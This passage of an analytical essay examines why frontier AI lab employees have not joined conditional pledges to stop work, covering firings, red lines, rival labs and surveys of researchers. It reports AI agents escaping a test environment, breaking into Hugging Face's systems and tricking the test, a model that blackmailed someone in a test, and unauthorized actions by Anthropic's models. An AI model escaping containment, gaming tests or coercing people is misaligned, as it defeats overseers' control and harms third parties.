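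Alexander writes that the leak accusations now seem false, and thinks OpenAI probably fired people close to the leak to make a point. The public evidence does not establish that. OpenAI has not described the further breach, so outsiders cannot check its account, but the researchers may not know everything the investigators found. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most outside commentators side with the researchers, though he accepts that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for saying so little.

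The dismissals could deter people from signing a pledge even if they were justified. Signers would probably have to deal with an outside organizer, perhaps over Signal, and would not know which contacts their employer might later call a breach of trust. Korbak says the three researchers have heard from former colleagues who are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, but his claim is plausible. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the letter's warning that the company's public statements could have a "chilling" effect.

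But these dismissals came too late to explain why no pledge had attracted signers by September 2026. Before October, Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent, and Korbak had written that he was happy to be allowed to criticise OpenAI. At least some employees were evidently not afraid to speak, yet none of them is known to have signed a pledge. The dismissals also did not end organizing. In November, Alexander wrote that employees who planned to stay and fight were increasingly interested in labour organization.

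### Whether critics can find another job

Blacklisting works only if companies turn away people they would otherwise want to hire, but several recent cases show rivals hiring them. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2024). Izmailov later worked at Anthropic too. In January 2026, OpenAI hired Barret Zoph from the AI startup Thinking Machines after reports that the startup had fired him for unethical conduct. OpenAI said it did not share those concerns, according to Fortune (2026). METR has since hired Greenblatt, despite OpenAI's suspicions about him.

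None of the accounts of OpenAI's dismissals describes other labs blacklisting the people it fired. This is only weak evidence that blacklisting does not happen, because companies would try to hide it. In 2010, the US Justice Department accused Google, Apple and four other technology companies of agreeing not to recruit one another's employees. Those agreements had stayed secret for years, though they were meant to limit competition for staff rather than to punish dissent.

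The researchers whom rivals hired also differ from people who sign a pledge. Leike had criticised one company and could go to another. Someone who had promised to stop work at any lab on a list would be unattractive to all of them. Each could reject her independently, and she would find it as hard to get a job as if they had secretly agreed not to hire her. This is a reason to prefer a pledge to stop work for a few months over a pledge to resign, because a signer who keeps her job doesn't need another lab to hire her.

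### Are researchers too valuable to fire?

Alexander replies that good AI researchers are too scarce for a company to fire in groups, so they hardly need the law's protection. A stoppage at every lab at once would strengthen his argument in one respect, because no lab could easily replace its researchers by hiring from a rival. The power to replace strikers permanently is of little use to a company that cannot find replacements within a few months.

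Companies do sometimes give way to their researchers. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people. Politics outside the company had also turned against AI by then, so the researchers' criticism may not have been the only reason.

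But a company can fire only a few signers and hope to frighten the rest. Suppose the engineer from the equity example, who has $4 million of unvested shares, is one of 100 signers whose names reach her employer. If the company fires three of them at random, she has a 3 percent chance of losing $4 million, so her expected cost of signing is $120,000, rather than the $20,000 assumed in the earlier example. If she expects her employer to tolerate the stoppage itself, the joint action must now be worth more than $14 million to her, up from $4 million.

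If only ten people have signed when the company fires three, her expected signing cost is $1.2 million, and the joint action must be worth more than $122 million. Scarcity therefore protects early signers least, because the company has fewer people to choose from. The threshold doesn't protect them, since the company can fire them before the pledge activates.

OpenAI's October dismissals show the limits of Alexander's claim about groups, though they don't refute it. Expertise and the prospect of bad publicity did not protect the three individuals who were dismissed. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had led an influential paper on monitoring models' reasoning, with co-authors from several leading labs. Their dismissal drew national news coverage and attention from lawmakers, but OpenAI stood by its decision.

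Safety researchers are among the people most likely to sign a conditional pledge, but they may have less bargaining power than their reputations suggest. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune, and the company kept releasing more capable models. A lab that wants to move faster may not expect losing safety staff to delay it seriously, though it may worry about its reputation.

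Junior engineers are presumably easier to replace than elite researchers. A visa holder with rare skills could probably find another sponsor quickly, but one with common skills would have to search under a 60-day deadline.

Scarcity and labour law tend to protect different people. The most valuable researchers may be supervisors, whom the National Labor Relations Act does not cover, while junior employees are covered but easier to replace if they strike. A pledge that needed 90 percent of engineers would have to persuade both groups. One that needed only a dozen leading researchers could rely more on their scarcity, but they would have to sign before knowing whether the others would.

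## Disagreement over whether and when to stop

Some lab employees do not want AI development to stop, so they would refuse a conditional pledge even if signing were safe and they would lose nothing by stopping. In the signer's rule, pB > s + ac, the value they place on the joint action, B, is zero or negative. A strike fund or stronger legal protection would reduce what they stand to lose, but they still wouldn't sign.

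### What AI researchers want

In an October 2023 survey, researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, as it would under a pledge that covered every lab. About 35 percent preferred slower progress, including only 5 percent who chose "much slower", while 27 percent preferred the current speed and 38 percent preferred faster progress.

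The earliest pledge proposal was made at about the same time. If engineers at the labs held similar views, it could not have reached its 90 percent threshold, no matter how large the bonus.

More researchers worry about catastrophe than want to slow down. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the next round of the survey, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

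But a researcher can believe this and still think the work is worthwhile. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Of these, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9 percent thought the risks were greater. When asked for their single greatest worry, about 3 percent named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation, though the rest did not necessarily dismiss extinction.

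Support for slowing down may have grown since then. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40 percent wanted the most advanced AI development to slow, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) puts support for slowing or stopping at more than half. Both reports may describe the same survey, with the higher figure including people who want a complete stop. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

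### How far the surveys apply to lab staff

These surveys mostly reached people outside the frontier labs. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. AI Impacts believes its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues where it found people to contact. About nine in ten people contacted for each of these two surveys did not respond. There is no publicly known survey of a representative sample of lab employees on whether they want to stop.

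Lab staff probably take the most extreme possibilities more seriously than academics do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs and four who had left them. Those at the labs said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work. Academics were more sceptical, and one said raising such ideas could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants thought people with a strong belief in advanced AI were more likely to join the labs.

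That belief doesn't necessarily make someone want to stop. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things a person can) is inevitable are more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If lab staff tend to believe in AGI, the labs may have more people who fear a disaster and more who want to hurry.

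Even employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" disagree about stopping, based on their statements in thezvi's post on the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an international slowdown or an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. More than nine in ten employees did not sign the letter and are presumably less worried on average.

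Some employees who see a serious danger think they reduce it by staying. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, but says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly lowered the risk, according to SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed him and 11 other current and former lab employees. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that the group overrepresents safety researchers.

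### How disagreement shrinks a pledge

Other employees would stop, but only if something happened first. They may not agree on what that should be.

Suppose 1,000 employees consider four red lines, which are acceptable to 60, 50, 40 and 30 percent of them. If a pledge requires signers to stop work when their company crosses any of the four, only people who accept all of them will sign. If an employee's opinion of one line has no bearing on her opinion of the others, the number who accept all four is

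1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = **36.**

A pledge containing only the most popular line would be acceptable to 600.

Opinions probably overlap, because someone who would stop over a minor incident would usually stop over a major one too. If they overlap completely, the 300 people who accept the least popular line also accept the other three.

| Form of the pledge | Accept it if opinions are independent | Accept it if opinions overlap completely |
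|---|---|---|
| One pledge with all four red lines | 36 | 300 |
| One pledge with the most popular line | 600 | 600 |
| Four separate pledges, at least one acceptable | 916 | 600 |

If the threshold is 100 and opinions are independent, the four-line pledge fails even if everyone who accepts its terms signs, while the one-line pledge succeeds if one in six of those who accept it sign.

An organizer could avoid most of this loss by letting each employee choose which red lines to sign up to and counting the signatures for each line separately. This would work less well for a pledge that covered several labs, because the most popular line at OpenAI might have little support at Anthropic. It also wouldn't help if a company would cross the most popular line only when it was too late to stop.

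### Too early or too late

Nearly everyone might agree to stop after an AI system killed a million people, but by then stopping might no longer help. An earlier warning leaves more time but may seem too minor to resign over. The person who suggested the shared resignation contract doubted that anyone would give up millions of dollars in equity because a model had more or less blackmailed someone in a test.

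The researchers in Field and colleagues' study disagreed about red lines, partly because it is hard to choose the right limit in advance. These red lines would trigger a major response from governments or developers, but a conditional pledge raises the same difficulty. One former lab researcher said that a line set too early could hold back useful work, and one set too late would be useless. A current lab researcher expected AI to pass any capability limit chosen now without much happening, which would make the limit look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed limits.

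A late red line also makes the signing cost matter more, because a pledge tied to an unlikely event will probably never take effect.

Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in an essay on the principles of an AI race that participants should write down in advance when they would stop, and plan how they would do it. This could help employees who might otherwise accept a series of small steps that they would have rejected as one large step. He thinks it is unrealistic to close a lab and send everyone home, and would have staff work on making existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones.

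His account of a dispute at OpenAI suggests that even an extreme danger may not produce agreement. The company was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous models. The highest risk level, "Critical", included systems that could help create a new biological threat capable of killing millions. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release such a system, and a senior executive asked whether there might be situations where one would want to.

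Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release systems at the two highest risk levels unless it could first reduce the risk. They won this promise without pledging to resign. Saunders later resigned because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, and he writes that many or all of the others who had spoken up also left.

### Keeping to the letter

A company may be able to do what the signers feared without crossing the line they wrote. If the red line is an AI system that carries out research with no human involvement, the company could have an employee approve each experiment with a click. If the red line is a particular score on a test, the company could stop running the test.

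A vague red line, such as "a serious loss of control", is harder to evade than a concrete one, but it leaves signers arguing over whether the company has crossed it. People who stand to lose millions of dollars by stopping have a reason to decide that it hasn't. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger that motivated it.

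Signers may also not know when their company has crossed a line. One lab researcher expected AI to take over research gradually, so there might be no obvious day to stop. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally. In that case, fewer people could raise the alarm.

Saunders thought OpenAI's promise had a similar weakness. The chief executive would decide whether a system had become safe enough to release, and could overrule the group set up to advise him. Employees who disagreed with his decision could not point to a clear breach.

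### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Employees could easily have verified a red line based on this commitment, because Anthropic publishes the policy. But like other early red lines, it gave employees only a weak reason to stop work, since no model became more dangerous on the day the policy changed. An employee who thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would only help less careful companies might even have welcomed the change.

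The change also exposes a loophole in pledges that would take effect when a company breaks its own safety framework, because the company can rewrite the framework first. A pledge could instead refer to the version in force when signing began. But signers who refused work that the new version allowed would find it harder to argue that they were refusing to break the law.

"Pacing the Frontier", the largest public action by Anthropic employees that year, did not ask the company to restore its promise, though some employees may have objected privately or left over the decision.

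### The attack on Hugging Face

A more serious candidate for a red line came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to SmartMania, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test worked and trick it. Employees could reasonably disagree about whether this was a loss of control or a badly isolated test that engineers could fix.

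A pledge with this red line could not have taken effect immediately, because signers would not have known the line had been crossed until OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days earlier.

The attack alarmed people inside and outside the labs, but they drew different conclusions. thezvi had thought it was premature to force labs to slow down, but now thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt. viemccoy, citing recent events, wanted more resources for alignment but still opposed stopping.

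The companies also took action, which gave their employees less reason to act. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated unauthorized actions by its models. But on August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

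This may have satisfied an employee who wanted a break for an investigation, but it would not have satisfied one who wanted to wait until researchers had solved alignment. A pledge therefore has to specify when signers will return to work as well as when they will stop. The May 2026 proposal sets a period of at least K months, but employees could disagree about K too.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September showed that people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, cited the recent hacks in describing the danger. Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or "call for different conditions".

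Employees seem to have treated the attack as a warning rather than a signal to collectively stop work. Their reaction is weak evidence of what they would have done under a pledge, because no group is publicly known to have agreed beforehand that such an attack would be a red line.

### Where disagreement matters less

Gao and viemccoy disagreed about stopping, but both could sign "Pacing the Frontier" because its wording avoided the question. As thezvi explains, it asked for preparations instead of immediate action, used the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the full danger. A conditional pledge can't be this vague, because it has to specify when signers will stop work.

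Employees have sometimes agreed on specific red lines. Google and OpenAI staff did so in the February letter on military use of their models, but they did not promise to stop work if their employers crossed those lines. DeepMind's UK staff, who had similar concerns, later voted for a union. Agreement on a narrow issue may have brought them closer to a pledge than employees who want to slow AI development in general.

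The May 2026 proposal doesn't contain a red line, so disagreement over red lines can't explain why it stalled. It could still fail if too few employees wanted to stop now. The number needed depends on N, the number of signers required at each lab.

If lab employees had the same views as the researchers in the October 2023 survey, 5 percent would prefer "much slower" progress. If no one else would consider signing, there would be about 280 potential signers at Anthropic, 510 at Google and 225 at OpenAI, based on the staff figures behind the letter's statistics for Anthropic and Google and the lower estimate of 4,500 for OpenAI. Each of these labs would have enough potential signers if N were 100, though xAI or the Chinese labs might not.

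Even with a threshold of N = 100, nearly half of the 225 people at OpenAI would have to sign despite the risk to their jobs and shares. A pledge with a low threshold could still reach it despite disagreement, but there would be few people to spare if fear or money deterred some of those who agreed.

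## Doubts that stopping work would slow AI development

An employee who badly wants AI development to slow down may still doubt that stopping work would slow it. If rival labs carried on, or colleagues and AI tools took over her research, she could lose her job and her shares and delay development by only a few weeks. In the signer's rule, this doubt lowers B, the value of the joint action to her.

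### The only employee and the only lab

A threshold protects a researcher from being the only employee who stops. But if all the required signers work at Anthropic, Anthropic could still be the only lab affected. To prevent that, the pledge would also have to require signers at rival labs.

Fear of being the only lab to slow down is common. The signed statement "Pacing the Frontier" says companies face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced by thezvi). Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, said his former colleagues see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

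The May 2026 proposal deals with both fears by requiring signers at every lab on its list. Nobody opened it for signatures, so it is unknown whether this condition would have reassured employees. Even if it had, they could still doubt that a stoppage would slow AI development much. The labs might replace the signers or use AI to do their work, and developers outside the pledge might catch up.

### How long a stoppage would delay the frontier

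Suppose the leading labs stop work for 12 months while a rival three months behind them continues at their old pace. The rival catches up after three months and is nine months ahead by the end of the year. The most capable AI that anyone has built is then about three months behind where it would have been if the leaders had kept working.

More generally, let T be the length of the stoppage and g the rival's gap, both in months. Let v be the rival's pace as a share of the leaders' old pace. At the end of the stoppage,

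**delay = g + (1 − v)T,**

up to a maximum of T. With a 12-month stoppage and a three-month gap, the result depends heavily on the rival's pace.

| Rival's pace during the stoppage | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| Half the leaders' old pace | 9 months |
| Three quarters | 6 months |
| The same | 3 months |
| A quarter faster | None |

If the leading labs stopped work, a rival that had been learning from them might slow down. Some American critics accuse Chinese labs of "distillation attacks", or training their models on the output of better ones. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, finds it hard to take that accusation seriously, but if it is true, those labs would have less to copy. But a rival might also speed up by attracting the leaders' customers and investors.

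Estimates of the gaps are rough. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These figures are therefore closer to upper limits than to averages. The table below treats "a few months" as three and assumes that the remaining developers continue at the leaders' old pace.

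| Who stops for 12 months | Nearest developer still working | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| One leading US lab | Another leading US lab | 0 to 3 months |
| All the leading US labs | A Chinese developer | Up to 6 to 12 months |
| All the leading US and Chinese labs | A smaller developer | Unknown, at most 12 months |

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company a significant part of its several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic delayed only the release of a finished model. If its researchers had also stopped work, it would presumably have lost more of its lead.

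These figures support a short pledge covering many labs. If all the leading US labs stopped for three months and the nearest Chinese developer was six months behind, nobody could catch up before they resumed, and the frontier would be delayed by the full three months. Stopping for 12 months would cost each signer four times as much pay but delay the frontier only twice as long. An organizer could therefore make the stoppage shorter than the best estimate of the US labs' lead.

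### Developers who would not sign

If an organizer drops the Chinese labs from the May proposal so that they cannot block it, those labs can keep working while the American labs stop. Coxon was hopeful about agreements among US labs to control the pace of development, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper report that reproduces his posts. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

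Open-weight developers publish the numerical values that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. A stoppage cannot recall models that are already public, and people outside the labs can keep improving them. But training a more capable model from scratch costs much more than modifying an existing one, so a well-funded open-weight company is a greater threat to a stoppage than thousands of hobbyists.

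Such a company may also see no reason to join. Vitalik describes people who expect AI to be a technological change on the scale of the industrial revolution, but not to replace everything humans do, so they want everyone to share it instead of leaving it to a small group in one country. A developer who thinks this way could treat an American stoppage as a chance to catch up.

Lovely is more optimistic about rivals when discussing employees who oppose military contracts. To the objection that OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would take any work that Google refused, he replies that those companies' employees have bargaining power too, and that one group's refusal sets an example for others. But the protest against Project Maven did not stop Palantir from taking over the work, and employees elsewhere would have little time to follow an example if a rival needs only three months to catch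 up.

### Whether a lab could carry on without the signers

The online post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges lab employees to quit. One reader, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50 percent, objected that a worried researcher's replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care much less about the danger. The reader argued that it would be better to stay until many employees were ready to press their bosses for a pause.

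This is an argument against quitting alone, and it almost supports a conditional pledge, because employees would learn from the pledge when enough colleagues were ready to quit. Alexander argues that a lab would also struggle to replace several hundred researchers at once.

But a pledge with a low threshold might involve few employees, and its effect would depend largely on what work they do. One hundred signers would be less than 2 percent of the staff that LinkedIn shows for Anthropic. If their absence slowed the company by 2 percent, a year-long stoppage would delay it by about a week. If they included most of the people who know how to train its largest models, the delay could be many times longer.

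AI tools might do some of the work of employees who stop. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it. It measures the amount of code, not the difficulty of the work, and leaves out choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to train next, so it does not mean that Anthropic could keep 80 percent of its pace with nobody at work.

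Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its own successor without human involvement, but might be able to soon. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic no longer uses it for research on more capable models, although safety work is exempt. It would have little reason to do this if the models contributed nothing important to research.

The reductions in delay caused by rivals and by replacement cannot simply be added together. In the earlier example of a 12-month stoppage with a rival three months behind, suppose the leading labs kept 40 percent of their normal pace by using AI and staff who had not signed. They would make just under five months of progress during the year, but the rival would still pass them and the delay would still be three months. Replacement would shorten the delay only if the labs kept more than three quarters of their normal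 pace. But if every serious developer had joined the stoppage, continuing at 40 percent of the normal pace would cut the delay from 12 months to about seven.

### The case for staying

Alexander's case for staying depends on Plan C, his fallback if the world does not agree to pause. In Vitalik's summary, careful companies widen their lead over less careful ones, then pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They work on safety during the pause and release their model just before the others catch up.

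Like a stoppage today, that final pause cannot usefully last much longer than the lead. The companies could also use up their lead only once, so someone who accepts the plan has a reason to refuse any pledge that would use it up now by pausing work on models less dangerous than later ones.

The plan's critics doubt that the lead would be long enough. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, Oliver Habryka told Alexander that it was "extremely wild" to expect to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Vitalik objects that the plan is equivalent to open nationalism about AI, because in both cases people who believe they are the good side race to build a dangerous technology first. His objection is stronger if employees at every lab consider their own employer the most responsible, as one reader of the 2023 pledge proposal thought they did, because they could then all follow Alexander's advice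 and end up racing one another.

The fear that the most cautious people would leave first is a strong objection to pledges to resign, but a much weaker one to pledges to stop work for a few months, as long as the employer takes the signers back. If a lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of them very worried, and 60 of those 100 resign, worried employees fall from 10 percent of the workforce to about 4 percent, and managers hear fewer objections. If the 60 instead take three months' leave and come back, the share returns to 10 percent.

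### What employees changed from inside

Staff influenced company policy in 2026, which gives some support to the argument for staying. Curi reports that OpenAI, whose staff say they pushed it to work with lawmakers, backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. A person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which is useful evidence of their influence because that person disliked the result. Researchers at Anthropic also complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

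An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that internal debate was good but the company's positions ultimately came from what it saw in its own technology. Curi's sources added that executives had adapted as the political backlash against AI grew and some regulation came to seem inevitable. All of these factors probably mattered, but none of the reports makes it possible to separate their effects.

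Most of these changes concerned laws, political donations and government contracts, and none required a lab to train its next model more slowly. Lovely thinks employees can influence whether their bosses sign a Pentagon contract, but doesn't expect them to divert the companies from what he sees as their main goal, building AI that can replace human workers.

Employees also can't oppose plans they don't know about. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. He thinks the secrecy made it difficult for anyone, inside or outside the company, to object. After public criticism, Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the bill, but Wiblin thought the planned changes would still leave states unable to stop a training run. He expects the company's policy team to make more concessions if employees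 keep pressing for them.

Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, stayed for a year to organize against military work. She helped arrange a demonstration in February 2026, and in April she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract. She resigned in October after deciding that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She objected to the military use of AI, not the pace of research, but her experience suggests that staying can persuade a person that a joint stoppage is needed.

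### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, and had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found the company's efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses human abilities without government action or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

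In his posts, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the risks. People at Anthropic understood them well, he wrote, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He resigned even though he acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Whether resigning would slow AI development matters much less to someone who resigns on principle or to warn the public.

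Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that the posts drew more than 100 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that the total had reached 169 million by September 13, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI drew. The number of people who saw them was presumably smaller, since one person can account for several views.

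Many colleagues recognised their own opinions in Coxon's warning. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, publicly supported the warning and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". At OpenAI, the safety researcher Julie Steele called for AI companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone.

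Executives also called for a slower pace that week. Altman told OpenAI staff that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until widely recognised safety standards existed. On September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him.

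The executives had reasons to speak out other than Coxon's resignation. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention on the Sunday before Coxon resigned. OpenAI and Anthropic had already endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", and staff at several labs had been meeting since the attack on Hugging Face in July. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi credits Coxon with the tipping point that led others to speak out. The timing is better evidence of this for his fellow employees, several of whom responded to him directly, than for the executives, who may already have been preparing their statements.

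### When companies slow down by themselves

Amodei then announced, on November 30, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That is at least as many people as a pledge with N = 100 would require at Anthropic, and they kept their salaries, shares and visas.

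An Anthropic employee could reasonably see less need for a pledge after a company-led pause, because B counts only what a pledge would add and the company had already provided part of the delay she wanted. But managers who have accepted the case for slowing down may also be more willing to tolerate a short stoppage, which would lower the activation cost, c.

The pause was also limited. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches complains that outsiders could not verify the original start date or the delay, and that Anthropic alone would decide when its security and alignment were good enough. Anthropic had released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on November 9.

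Anthropic's rivals did not stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 around the same time, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. If either company was level with Anthropic, the calculation above suggests that Anthropic's six-week pause delayed frontier AI development little or not at all. Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply.

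In June 2026, Anthropic made its own conditional pledge, offering to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches predicted that Anthropic would never have to keep the promise because at least one rival would refuse. Employee proposals that give each lab a veto have the same weakness.

There were hardly any company-led pauses before the summer of 2026, so they can't explain why nobody had signed a pledge by then. They may have reduced interest in pledges since, but they did not satisfy everyone. In November, Alexander suggested in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* that organized staff hold the companies to their September promises, for example by setting a deadline for hiring independent evaluators. He thought this would help even trustworthy executives, because their promises are hard to believe when nobody inside the company can enforce them.

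### A signal to governments

A stoppage that barely delayed frontier AI development might still persuade governments to act. Suppose a law would delay development by two years, and a stoppage would raise the chance of passing it by 10 percentage points. The stoppage would then add an average of 2.4 months of delay through the law, nearly as much as the three months gained directly in the earlier example. Alexander hopes that two unions could negotiate the beginnings of a pause and impose it on their employers, and that a government could later make it part of an international agreement.

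The reaction to Coxon shows that lawmakers do notice. Members of Congress from both left and right, including Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, called for investigations and regulation. Representative Ro Khanna described the outpouring from AI workers as a "wake-up call". Yet at the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law to limit how fast AI could improve itself.

Coxon got this attention without a threshold. An employee whose main aim is to alert politicians can resign or speak out immediately, without waiting for hundreds of colleagues. A joint stoppage would probably be a stronger signal because it would show that many people were willing to make a sacrifice. It could also alarm officials whose main fear is losing to China.

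### The cost of waiting

Stopping work may achieve less if employees wait for better evidence or a clearer red line. Lovely expects researchers to lose their bargaining power once AI can fully automate their work, though he thinks this will take longer than in the most aggressive forecasts. Alexander thinks it could begin in 2027 and urges employees to act soon.

If every serious developer's researchers stopped work for a year, and AI systems and the remaining staff could keep up 20 percent of normal progress, the stoppage would delay the frontier by 9.6 months. If the stoppage started a year later, and they could by then keep up 60 percent, the delay would be only 4.8 months. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly the labs could progress without their researchers.

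The same trend undermines Alexander's case for staying. His plan depends on careful employees being able to influence their companies when AI is close to becoming dangerously powerful, but that may be when the companies need them least. A pledge tied to a late red line has the same problem, because it might take effect when the signers' absence no longer matters much. Employees who expect automation soon therefore have a reason to prefer a short stoppage now, even though it would use up part of the lead that Alexander wants to save.

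## The lack of a trusted organizer

Nobody is publicly known to have opened a conditional pledge at a frontier lab, so employees who wanted a short stoppage had none to sign, and the lack of signatures doesn't show that employees refused. Their reluctance may still be the reason no pledge exists, because potential organizers who expect few signatures have little incentive to start collecting them. But it's also possible that enough employees were willing to sign and nobody they trusted asked them.

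### Proposals that nobody ran

None of the three LessWrong authors is known to have begun collecting names. The first two did not say who would pay the bonus or hold the signatures. The third, who made a proposal in May 2026, could not lead the project and had no full solution for verifying signers anonymously.

That problem was also an obstacle to the survey planned as the first step. The ethics board would have wanted to know how the survey would protect respondents who might be identifiable and were describing plans that could get them fired.

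A campaigner who didn't plan to publish research could probably have skipped the ethics review. In the United States, such review mainly applies to research at universities and other institutions that take federal money, and a campaign doesn't usually need it to ask its supporters what they would do. The campaigner would still have had to keep the answers secret.

### What an organizer has to do

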